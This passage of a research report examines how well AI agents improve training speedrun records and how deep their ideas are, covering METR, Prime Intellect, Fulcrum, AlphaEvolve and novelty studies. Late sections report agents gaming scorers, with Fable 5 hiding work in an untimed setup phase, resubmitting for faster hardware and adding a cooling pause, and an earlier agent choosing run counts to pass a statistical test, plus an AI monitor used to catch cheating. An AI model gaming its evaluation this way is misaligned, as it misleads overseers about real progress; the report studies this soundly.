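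METR hopes that comparisons between models will hold up even if the price is wrong. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at $1,000, but the difference between $120 and $160 is too small to mean much. A horizon in dollars needs more caution, because a plausible error in the human estimate can change it by a factor of ten or more.

### Measuring the saving instead

A sensible sponsor would switch to people well before the horizon, at the switching point from the previous section. METR calls the money saved up to that point the cost saving. It is the largest gap between what people would have charged for the agent's gain and what the agent spent:

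cost saving = max over x of [ s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x ]

Here s_H⁻¹ converts a score into the amount people would need to spend to reach it. In the previous section's example, the agent had a horizon of $34,000 but saved only about $11,600. The horizon and the savings are close only when an agent makes nearly all its gains for very little money and then stops.

The published horizons set an upper limit on the saving from Opus 4.8. People would have charged $3,750 for its 1.5% improvement. Its gains cost at least $1,000 per 1% after the first $120, so reaching 1.5% must have cost at least $1,500. It can therefore have saved at most about $2,250, which is less than 1% of what METR estimates people had put into the contest.

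METR considers the saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate. The saving also depends on the apple-picking model's assumption that people make the same percentage progress after the agent's work as before it.

Once agents beat people at every budget, there is no longer a horizon, but we can still compare how much each spends to get the same result. By this measure, people were still cheaper. They would spend $3,750 for a gain of 1.5%, while Opus 4.8 had a budget of $10,000, about 2.7 times as much.

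### What could change the result

METR suspects that its own harness wasted money. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, while the human contributors had usually worked on a single GPU and moved to a full machine only for final tests. If experiments were 80% of Opus 4.8's costs and a better harness could avoid nearly all of that spending, the agent would have gained its first 1.3% for about $660 instead of $3,300. Its horizon still couldn't exceed $3,750, because it found only 1.5% in total. But the saving would rise to at least $2,640, so the inefficiency matters more for an agent's value than for its horizon. A better harness might also change what agents look for. When METR moved from one machine to four, the agents seemed to become slightly more ambitious.

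The starting code already contained work by other agents, which probably shortened the horizons. In an April note, METR (2026) lists four earlier records that credit an AI agent alongside a person, and grades all four as shallow to moderate. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. Two of the other records, credited to the agents Hiverge and Aster, saved 1.2% and 1.7%, each about as much as Opus 4.8 saved in its whole run. Opus 4.8 might well have found some of these improvements if the starting code hadn't already included them.

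Contamination biases the comparison in the opposite direction. METR first started agents from record 12, set in November 2024, but discarded those runs after finding that the models knew about later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. GPT-5.5 mentioned no records but made changes very similar to three of them. Record 78 is recent enough that only Opus 4.8 could have seen later ones in training, and it showed no knowledge of them when METR asked. This is some evidence against contamination, but GPT-5.5's earlier run suggests that a model can use what it has read without saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic also haven't disclosed whether they train models on the speedrun itself.

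The horizon applies only to agents that work alone. People who direct agents might do better than either would alone, though METR's earlier research includes evidence that AI assistance can make people slower. A direct test would compare researchers with and without AI on the same problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes close. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had an AI model, the pilot measures the advantage of the newer model over the older one, but not of either over working unaided.

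Newer models have also overtaken all six that METR tested. On Prime Intellect's optimizer board, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. METR now uses a restricted version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to evaluate models before release. METR (2026) included it in tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In observations made that month and published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on its strong performance in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic.

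## Whether newer models and longer runs raise the ceiling

When an agent's score stops improving, either the agent can't find the remaining improvements or few remain. An experimenter can tell which by keeping the task and starting code fixed while varying the model and the budget. If an older model catches up when it gets more time, the newer one is only faster. If the older model stalls and the newer one keeps improving, the newer one can find improvements the older one can't. If both stall at the same score, the limit probably lies in the task, the rules or the harness.

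METR varied the model in its six speedrun tests but ran each model only once, for at most five days. Prime Intellect has run many more tests on the optimizer track, which counts training steps.

### A record built on public ideas

In Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiment, Claude Code and Codex started from the standard Muon optimizer, which needs 3,500 steps. The best public record at the time was 3,225 steps, according to *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, Prime Intellect's archive of the runs. Both agents could read other entrants' code throughout.

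| Stage | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First session, working separately | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| After the agents exchanged notes | | 3,205 |
| Only new ideas allowed | No improvement | No improvement |
| Second session | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third session | 2,930 | 2,950 |

By the end of the second session, people had overtaken both agents and lowered the record to 2,990. In the third session, the agents built on a recent human entry and beat that record. Claude Code later thanked the contest's participants in a note, writing that one contributor's methods, including Contra-Muon, had become "literally the backbone" of its final version.

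Claude Code found Contra-Muon partly by luck. Neither agent reliably checked for new human entries while running, but Claude Code kept stopping, and when Prime Intellect restarted it, it looked at the latest entries and found Contra-Muon. Codex rarely stopped, so it had fewer chances to see new entries. Codex also took about 74 hours to get from NorMuon to MuonEq, although the two methods are nearly identical. NorMuon evens out the rows of each update after Muon's main calculation, and MuonEq does so before it.

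The final versions also relied on a questionable technique. Claude Code set a schedule for 3,050 steps but stopped training at about 2,930, when the loss reached the target, and Codex did much the same. On the speedrun's main track, the maintainer rejected a similar change by Opus 4.8 as brittle.

Between the first two sessions, Prime Intellect tested the agents' originality by requiring every idea to pass a novelty check, so that they could not simply recombine published methods. The agents produced many ideas but could not make any of them work.

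The agents often tested ideas badly, which weakens that result as evidence against their ideas. They sometimes dropped a new optimizer after a poor result without first adjusting the learning rate. In the first session, they gave up early on SOAP, an existing optimizer. Both final versions in the third session used SOAP for part of the network, after human contributors had submitted entries based on it. An agent that had invented SOAP in the first session would probably have abandoned it.

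There was also no human comparison. The inventor of Paired Head Attention told METR that about 29 of 30 ideas had failed, so people working under the same rule might also have gone some time without a success.

### The same contest without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that its agents had focused too much on other people's entries, so in August 2026 it cut off their internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200 GPUs. The agents started from a tuned version of Muon that needs 3,290 steps. They knew that a better method existed but not what it was. The human record for comparison was 2,600 steps, which the contest had not yet formally accepted.

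To claim a new record, an agent had to train its version eight times on fixed seeds. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of the usual 3.28, a threshold that a version with no real advantage would pass about once in a thousand tries. An agent in an earlier experiment had exploited the statistical test by choosing how many runs to count. In this experiment, a separate AI monitor checked every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

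Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closes 81.7% of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234, or 8.1%.

In May, GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in the same harness, 284 fewer than in August. The August run was much shorter, at 1.1 days and 185 experiments, and the test for a record was stricter by about 40 steps, but neither difference seems likely to explain the gap. When GPT-5.5 worked separately from Claude Code in May, it reached only 3,296 steps. Most of its later progress came after it received Claude Code's notes and newer human methods.

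None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Everything in the winning versions resembles published work, such as limits on the size of updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging parameters near the end of training. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest. Easy access to existing ideas doesn't seem to be the cause. In a few trial runs, agents with a paper-search tool were, if anything, slightly less creative than agents without one.

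### What separated strong runs from weak ones

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the stronger ones tested them better. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one unlucky seed, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method, row normalization, because of its own scaling bugs. The strongest models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and used eight only when the result looked promising.

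They also retried ideas that had failed before. An idea that does nothing in one version of the program may help once other parts have changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning an optimizer constant it had already tried under an earlier recipe. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made the program worse but improved it together. One of Fable 5's late retests saved 31 steps.

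The stronger models also pruned more. After adding an improvement, they removed the other parts one at a time to see which still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new form of normalization had made them useless. In May, the agents had mostly kept adding parts, and Prime Intellect organized the pruning. Removing harmful parts from Claude Code's final version saved about 20 steps.

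How agents handled noise shows why testing matters. The noise estimate in Prime Intellect's instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered that repeating the same code with the same seed still gives slightly different losses, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two versions more precisely by running both with the same seed.

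The acceptance rule implies that losses from different seeds have a standard deviation of about 0.0013. Suppose a change truly lowers the loss by 0.001, and rerunning with the same seed produces a quarter as much variation as changing the seed.

| Test | Chance that the better version looks worse |
|---|---|
| One run of each version, different seeds | 29% |
| Eight runs of each version, different seeds | 6% |
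| One run of each version, same seed | 1% |

The last figure also assumes the change helps equally on every seed, which won't be exactly true. Even so, the right test can take less compute and be more reliable.

With any of these tests, detecting an improvement half as large with the same confidence takes four times as many runs. An agent's progress can therefore slow because the remaining gains are too small for its tests to detect, even if it has plenty of good ideas. In the apple-picking model, an agent's reach is a fixed share of the improvements, but on a noisy task that share depends partly on how carefully the agent tests and how many experiments it can run.

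Some models saved GPU time by simulating an idea first. Muon's main calculation is meant to give every direction in an update the same strength. Kimi K3 found settings that did this almost perfectly in a simulation, with strengths between 0.999 and 1.001 instead of 0.68 and 1.13. The loss in real training was slightly worse, so Kimi K3 kept the original settings. In another run, it used a small artificial problem to find a bug in its version of SOAP. Fixing the bug cut the loss from 4.79 to 3.57, but Muon had reached 3.31, so Kimi K3 abandoned SOAP. People had already found a way to get gains from SOAP on this contest, so that run missed at least one known improvement.

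### How far the ceiling moved

For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. The table shows how much the extra time added for seven of the models, based on figures from Prime Intellect's public board.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Gap closed | Final steps | Gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
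| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 24% | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 25% | 3,105 | 27% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so a small difference between models is weak evidence that one is better. The clearest comparison between generations is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Each ran for about three days in the same harness, and Opus 5 finished 98 steps ahead. But newer versions were not always better. GLM 5.2 closed 20% of the gap, while GLM 5.3 never produced a valid record.

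Better models made much more difference than extra experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 960 experiments and Fable 5 about 810, but Fable 5 finished 316 steps ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol took six days to reach the level that Opus 5 reached in one.

This shows that the newer models are faster, but it is weaker evidence that they can ultimately achieve more. Opus 4.8 took three days to get about as far as Fable 5 got in one. It was still improving when its run ended, and had gained more in its last two days than in its first. Given a few more weeks, it might have reached 2,726 steps or stalled well short of that. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 also comes partly from its longer run, since they were only 35 steps apart after a day and Fable 5 then ran for three times as long. But Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 led the other models under every method it used to equalize the budgets.

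Even the longest run leaves the ceiling uncertain. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. Two different curves fit those figures. The first has no ceiling and saves about 91 steps each time the running time doubles, so Fable 5 would reach the human record after about 23 days. The second levels off at a step count of about 2,725, which would mean Fable 5 had already reached its ceiling. The curves differ most in the middle of the run. After four days, the first predicts a step count of about 2,830 and the second about 2,760. Prime Intellect has published the full records of its runs, so anyone can check which prediction is closer.

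### A newer model beats an older agent's record

Fulcrum (2026), in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, tested whether newer models can beat a record set by an earlier agent in a different contest. The goal of the contest is to train a network to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one A100 GPU. An AI system from the company Hiverge held the record, at 1.98 seconds. Fulcrum gave Hiverge's code to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model had five runs, each with 100 million tokens and no internet access.

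Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the record. Fable 5's best version averaged 1.828 seconds over 200 repeats, 7.6% less than the record. Its main change was to begin training on images shrunk from 32×32 pixels to 24×24 and then enlarge them in stages. Training needs slightly more steps to reach the target accuracy, but the early steps are so much faster that the total time falls. The technique is common in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR records. Four of Fable 5's five runs included some form of it.

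The two older models also thought of the idea. Opus 4.8 listed it as a possible improvement, then wrongly recalled that an existing solution already used it, and never tested it. GPT-5.5 considered it but didn't try it either. In Prime Intellect's August runs, too, the stronger model succeeded with an idea that weaker models had also had.

Fulcrum also started the two older models from an easier point, an earlier human solution that takes 2.59 seconds. From there they appeared to gain about 23%, but most of that came from shortening a training schedule that Fulcrum had deliberately made too long so that the starting code would reliably reach 94%.

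The automatic scorer recorded a 22% improvement for Fable 5, about three times the real gain after Fulcrum's correction. Fable 5 had moved some of the work into a setup phase that the scorer didn't time. It had also resubmitted the same code to try to get a faster machine, and added a 60-second pause to let the GPU cool before the timed part.

Some of this began after real progress had stopped. In the best run, Fable 5 said its work was complete after using half of its tokens. The harness prompted it to keep going, and it then came up with the cooling pause. In another run, the agent responded to such a prompt with about 60 rounds of trying to get a faster machine. A larger budget can therefore raise the score after the agent has run out of real improvements, which hides the ceiling the experiment is supposed to find. Prime Intellect's optimizer contest is less vulnerable to this because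 it counts steps rather than time.

### Catching up with people and going beyond them

These results seem contradictory because the agents started from different points and could read different material. The table also includes NanoGPT-Bench, a May 2026 benchmark from Intology, whose design and result Prime Intellect summarizes.

| Test | Access to human work | Budget | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
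| Prime Intellect, May | Current entries, online | About 14,000 GPU-hours for two agents | Beat the human record by 2% |
| Intology, May | No internet | About 2.7 days on eight H100s | Recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress |
| Fulcrum, July | No internet, but started from the record | 100 million tokens per run | Beat the record by 7.6% |
| Prime Intellect, August | No internet, started from tuned Muon | Up to 8.7 days on eight H200s | Closed 82% of the gap to the human record |

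Intology's result and GPT-5.5's 8% in August suggest that models available in the spring of 2026 could rediscover little of people's recent progress on their own. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that earlier agents struggled to reproduce speedrun records even with detailed hints. By August 2026, Fable 5 found most of an equivalent gain with no hint except that a better method existed.

But closing a gap that people have already closed is easier than going past the best known result, because the gap proves that improvements exist. Beyond that result, people have already found many of the improvements an agent would otherwise find, and nobody knows how many are left. Fable 5's 82% is measured against the human record, which is probably not the best possible result, so it probably overstates the share of the possible saving that Fable 5 found. That share would be 44% if the best possible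 program needed 2,000 steps and 25% if it needed 1,000.

Success at the frontier means something different when agents have access to human records. In May, the agents beat the human record by 60 steps, but they had most of its ingredients. The result shows that they can combine and tune recent work faster than the people who produced it, which is useful to a laboratory, but not that they could have kept improving if people had stopped contributing. People then cut the record by several hundred more steps.

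Models without internet access can still use what they remember from training. Fulcrum found that Fable 5 had memorized the whole Hiverge solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorized the older human one. A newer model may therefore do better in a contest partly because its training data include more of the contest's history. Prime Intellect acknowledges that its 18 models had training data from different periods. It considers this a minor problem because most of the models found similar ideas, but it hasn't measured how much newer training data helped.

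Most of the organizations behind these tests also have a commercial interest in the subject. *Own Your Intelligence* explains that Prime Intellect sells tools for training models. The company also makes the harness Prime Agent, which it included in the August tests. Kimi K3 finished 44 steps lower with Prime Agent than with its own developer's harness, but the difference is too small to tell from noise. Intology builds research agents, including Locus, which METR lists among the agents credited with a speedrun record. Recursive has also run automated research on the speedrun. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* describes the company's goal of having AI improve itself and its agreement with Amazon's cloud business to pursue this. Fulcrum is developing a benchmark for AI research. Prime Intellect's finding that no agent invented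 a new method is more credible because it runs against the company's interest.

A stricter test would start Fable 5 and an older model from the 2,600-step code, without internet access, and run both until they stopped improving. Prime Intellect's board also doesn't include Opus 5.5. METR has tested that model, but only on its own budget version of the speedrun, so METR's results can't simply be added to the comparison.

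## Judging how deep an improvement is

A score measures how much an agent improved a program, but to judge how original the improvement was, someone has to read the change and compare it with what people already knew. In April 2026, a METR researcher did this for the first 77 records of the NanoGPT speedrun, which 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Together, those records made training 31 times as fast. With help from Claude Code, the researcher read the code behind each record and graded the record for depth and for provenance, meaning where the idea came from.

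### METR's grades

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field | A table of vectors for pairs of neighboring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases during training |
| Shallow | Installing a library or adjusting a setting | Upgrading to PyTorch 2.5.0 |

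Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices (large grids of numbers), and at each training step an optimizer such as Muon calculates an update for every matrix. An update combines many directions of change. Usually a few are strong and the rest weak, so training mostly follows the strong ones. Muon makes them all about equally strong. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon shrinks the update and then applies a short formula five times, which changes the strength s of each direction as follows (the constants come from Jordan's code):

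s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A direction that starts at a strength of 0.5 ends at about 0.77, while one that starts at 0.01, 50 times weaker, ends at about 0.70. The formula needs little more than matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly.

Paired Head Attention, from January 2026, is also among the deeper ideas. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which separately relates tokens to earlier ones. Paired Head Attention interleaves the data of two heads into one sequence twice as long, so each head can also use the other's data. METR found no clear precedent for it. The PyTorch upgrade, by contrast, took the contributor almost no thought, because PyTorch's developers had already done the work.

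METR classifies an idea's provenance as invented if the idea originated in the speedrun, adapted if a contributor significantly changed existing work, and imported if the contributor used existing work unchanged. Muon and Paired Head Attention were invented. The U-Net pattern, which passes information from early layers straight to late ones, was adapted from a 2015 design for computer vision. FlashAttention 3, a fast attention routine from a public library, was imported.

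Other graders could reasonably disagree with some of these labels. Muon could count as adapted, because Jordan traces its central calculation to a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse and worked out many of its details in a separate contest on CIFAR-10 images. The U-Net record, which saved 8%, also doubled the learning rate, so part of that saving may come from an adjustment that METR would call shallow.

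### How much the shallow ideas contributed

Shallow and moderate changes together made the program about 21 times as fast. That sounds like two-thirds of the 31-fold total, but speed-ups multiply, so the deeper ideas contributed only the remaining factor of about 1.5. On a log scale, the share of the shallow and moderate changes is

ln 21 / ln 31 = 3.04 / 3.43 ≈ 89%

An agent that could make only such changes would therefore have had many to make. Large gains from simple changes are common elsewhere too. Cunningham and Shetty mention a benchmark task on which an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard mathematical library.

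Imported ideas account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ones for 3.0 and invented ones for 1.6, which is only about a seventh of the total on a log scale. But the contest began well behind current research, and the first 20 records mostly came from catching up. Muon was the only invention among them, while about a third of the later records were inventions.

Muon accounts for a factor of 1.26 out of the 1.6, which leaves about 1.27 for all later inventions. The program became 2.1 times as fast after Muon, so inventions brought roughly a third of the later gains on the log scale. They also made up a third of the later records, so a typical invention sped up the program about as much as a typical borrowed idea.

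This accounting probably gives deep ideas too little credit, because it credits each record only with its own gain. Muon's factor rises from 1.26 to 1.63 if the two records that soon refined it are included. If METR graded both refinements as shallow or moderate, crediting them to Muon would raise the deeper ideas' share from 11% to 19%.

### What four agent records can show

METR graded none of the four records credited to AI agents as deep or invented. Aster refined GPU code, and Hiverge's agent replaced slow loops with library calls. Locus merged two GPU operations to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. Station raised the learning rate's lower limit and started training on short sequences.

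This may seem to confirm that agents find only shallow improvements, but METR notes that four recent human records picked at random might look much the same. If a third of recent records are inventions, the chance that four random ones include none is

(2/3)⁴ ≈ 20%

Deep ideas are probably rarer than inventions, so their absence from four records is even weaker evidence. The table shows how many agent records without a single example would be needed before the probability of seeing none by chance fell below 5%.

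| Share of human records with the property | Chance that four have none | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 20% | 8 |
| 1 in 5 | 41% | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 29 |

These numbers apply only if agents never produce such ideas. If agents invent half as often as people, so that a sixth of their records are inventions, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require almost 50 records. The speedrun is unlikely to have that many records credited to agents soon, and the people who submit them choose which results to send in.

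A faster way to get a larger sample is to run agents specifically to find improvements and grade every one that survives re-validation. None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, which is stronger evidence than the four records. But nobody ran 153 human researchers under the same conditions, and the runs used only 18 models, so they are less independent than 153 researchers would be. The maintainer's view that most agent changes in METR's later test just adjusted settings also suggests that agents mostly find easy improvements, though it covers only ten changes.

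### Tests that rely less on a grader's opinion

Other signs that an improvement is deep are that it works at a larger scale, that others adopt it, that later ideas build on it, and that it was missing from earlier literature.

Muon does well on the first three questions. Cunningham and Shetty list three large models that used it, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. PyTorch now includes Muon among its standard optimizers, and variants such as NorMuon build on it. Muon does less well on the last question because of the paper by Bernstein and Newhouse.

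Each test can mislead when used alone. Wide adoption may only show that something is useful and easy to install, as when thousands of projects install a new version of PyTorch. A literature search can make an idea look newer than it is if contributors have shared it only in code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* points out that many of the human improvements in the speedrun's 2025 series of records had not appeared anywhere outside the project.

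### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for designing algorithms, in May 2025. It keeps a population of programs, and language models repeatedly rewrite some of the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

One of its best-known results is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. When it was announced, the rule had been in use for more than a year and had recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, so it clearly works at scale. Adoption is weaker evidence than for Muon, because the company that uses the rule also built the agent. The rule may still have been hard to find, even though DeepMind calls it simple.

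A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described many more uses. In two days the agent found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The strongest candidate for a deep idea is a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips, and that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called counterintuitive. That is some evidence of depth, but it is Google's own description, and chip designers elsewhere would need to see the circuit to judge it.

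Other groups have mostly built on AlphaEvolve's search method. Several have written similar open-source systems, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Because people designed the search method, its influence is little evidence of how deep the agent's own discoveries are.

### TTT-Discover

AlphaEvolve's language models don't change while it works on a problem. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead kept training the model on the one problem it was solving. Their method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts at a time, adjusts the model to favor the best ones, and repeats this 50 times. This costs about $500 per problem.

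Ordinary training of this kind maximizes the average score, which discourages risky attempts. TTT-Discover instead maximizes

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much the best attempts count. Suppose a safe approach always scores 1, while a risky one scores 2 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. The safe approach has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. With β set to 10, the safe approach gets 10 on the new measure and the risky one gets 17.7, so training favors the risky one. If agents are timid partly because of how developers train them, as Karpathy's remarks might suggest, an objective like this could help.

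The results are impressive, but the ideas behind them look moderate at most. For one GPU routine from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, TTT-Discover's code took 2,198 microseconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. It was also faster than the best human entry on GPU types that TTT-Discover had not used for timing during training. The contest's organizers judged the strategy "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". The code merged small operations, used lower-precision numbers and left the largest multiplication to an existing library. The organizers also warned that the lower precision might cause errors in full-scale use.

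A mathematical result is harder to grade. In 1955 Erdős asked about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups. If you subtract every number in one group from every number in the other, some differences occur more often than others. The problem is to choose the groups so that the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For large n, that minimum count is a fixed fraction of n, and each new construction lowers the known upper bound on that fraction.

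| Year | Found by | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Haugland | 0.382002 |
| 2016 | Haugland | 0.380927 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| January 2026 | TTT-Discover | 0.380876 |
| March 2026 | AI agents at Together AI | 0.380871 |

The older entries come from *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, an online history of the problem, and the last comes from Together AI's *erdos minimum overlap* (2026). TTT-Discover's gain was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, but Haugland's 2016 improvement was about 19 times as large as all three AI gains combined. The true value is at least 0.379005, so the AI systems have closed about 3% of the gap Haugland left.

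Small gains can still contain a new idea. TTT-Discover's construction is asymmetric, while AlphaEvolve's was symmetric, and a mathematician who reviewed the result confirmed that the bound improves on earlier ones. But the program that found it combined standard optimization techniques. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the same model 25,600 independent attempts without any extra training, and the best reached 0.380906, which beats AlphaEvolve's bound too. Since repeated attempts alone can beat that bound, beating it is weak evidence of insight.

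Later improvements were mostly refinements. *EinsteinArena new SOTA*, a collection of bounds found by AI agents, lists an improvement of 0.00000004 on another of TTT-Discover's results. One would expect gains this small if agents have nearly reached the limit of standard optimization on these problems, though a new type of construction could still bring a larger gain.

### Ideas in bulk

Agents can also propose ideas faster than anyone can test them, which makes much larger samples possible. Tang and Yang (2026) generated 37,802 ideas in 19 areas of AI research for *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. For each idea, they gave a system the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked it to propose something new. They paired six language models with four systems, which ranged from a single prompt to a discussion between several agents.

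They then converted every idea and every human paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the similarity between them. A similarity of 1 means two texts are identical by this measure.

| Comparison | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to others in the same area | 0.82–0.84 | 0.77 |
| Similarity to the five starting papers | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The human papers in the second row were later work that cited at least two of the starting papers. AI ideas were more alike than the human papers and stayed closer to their sources, whichever system or model produced them. The research question already appeared in one of the five starting papers for 85% of the AI ideas, and the method matched one for 63%.

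Part of the clustering comes from the experiment's design. Tang and Yang drew 2,140 sets of five from only 1,035 papers, so each paper was used about ten times on average, and every combination of system and model received the same sets. People who write papers have usually read far more than five abstracts. The comparison with later human work is also uneven, because the human researchers could draw on research that appeared after the starting papers.

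The six models were small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and far weaker than the agents that led the speedrun tests, but later work with stronger systems found a similar pattern. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports that researchers read 20 ideas from AI systems and found that 17 combined elements of the supplied papers, while the corresponding human ideas did not. When GPT-6 Astra applied the same criterion to the full set, the share was 78%.

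An improvement that combines known ideas can still be deep. METR counts the speedrun's table of token pairs as a deep invention, although the table combines a technique from 2017 with ideas from the company DeepSeek. Muon is a new answer to the old question of how to train a model faster, so it would probably add no new research question on Tang and Yang's measure. A fair comparison of people and agents has to apply the same standard to both.

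An earlier experiment in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) seems to contradict these findings. Experts had ten days to write one idea each without AI tools, and reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts'. The results can both be true, because a single AI idea may look new to a reviewer who doesn't see the hundreds of similar ones the same model would produce.

### What can bias a grade

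METR's top grade requires wide adoption, which takes time. A grader in October 2024 would have known only that Muon cut the time by 21% in a small contest. Brunborg's table of hints produced a huge gain but can't yet qualify because it is only a few weeks old. The agents' four records were at most a few months old when METR graded them. It would be fairer to compare them only with human records of the same age, or to grade every record when it appears and again a year later.

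Knowing who had an idea can also sway a grader. The speedrun's history names the contributors, and METR was interested in whether agents produce shallower work than people. Blind review avoids this problem, as in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, where the 79 reviewers did not know which ideas came from a model. Regrading the speedrun blind would require removing names and rewriting the descriptions in one style, because AI-written text is often easy to recognize.

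AI graders are cheap enough to read every record, but they make their own errors. An AI grader that sees mainly finished code might misjudge depth, just as METR's AI judge underestimated hours of human work. GPT-6 Astra's 78% is close to the 17 out of 20 (85%) that people found, but graders can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual ideas. Having two people grade the same sample independently would show how much the labels depend on the grader.

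Published records also leave out failures. In May 2026 three Yale students cut the speedrun record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). For the four agent records, nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts came first or how much computing they used. The code may not show whether an improvement came from an insight on the thirtieth attempt or a lucky hit on the twenty-thousandth. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reporting every task they tried, including one GPU contest where TTT-Discover did not beat the best human and a mathematical bound where AlphaEvolve still had the better result.

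How much people helped is the hardest thing for an outsider to judge. Each of the four agent records also credits a person, who may have chosen the target, suggested the idea or only submitted the result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People also suggested techniques in some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they never intervened in TTT-Discover's search. A published log of every human message would let a grader separate the agent's ideas from those of the people running it.

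## Testing agents on research that has no single score

The agents in the contests described so far all tried to improve a score that someone else had chosen. This makes the work easier, because an agent finds out after each experiment whether its idea helped, and it never has to decide which question to ask or what evidence would answer it. Models have probably also been trained more on such tasks than on the rest of research, since AI companies can reward success on them automatically. Lambert's complaint about narrow targets depends on the same distinction between research with a set score and research without one.

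Some developers have tested the rest of the job by sending AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* explains why such results are weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Developers can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes. If reviewers accept one poor paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 can expect two acceptances.

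### Shadow evaluations

The same paper introduces an alternative called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. That paper's authors then review what the agent produces. The first two tests, in mid-2026, used papers submitted to NeurIPS.

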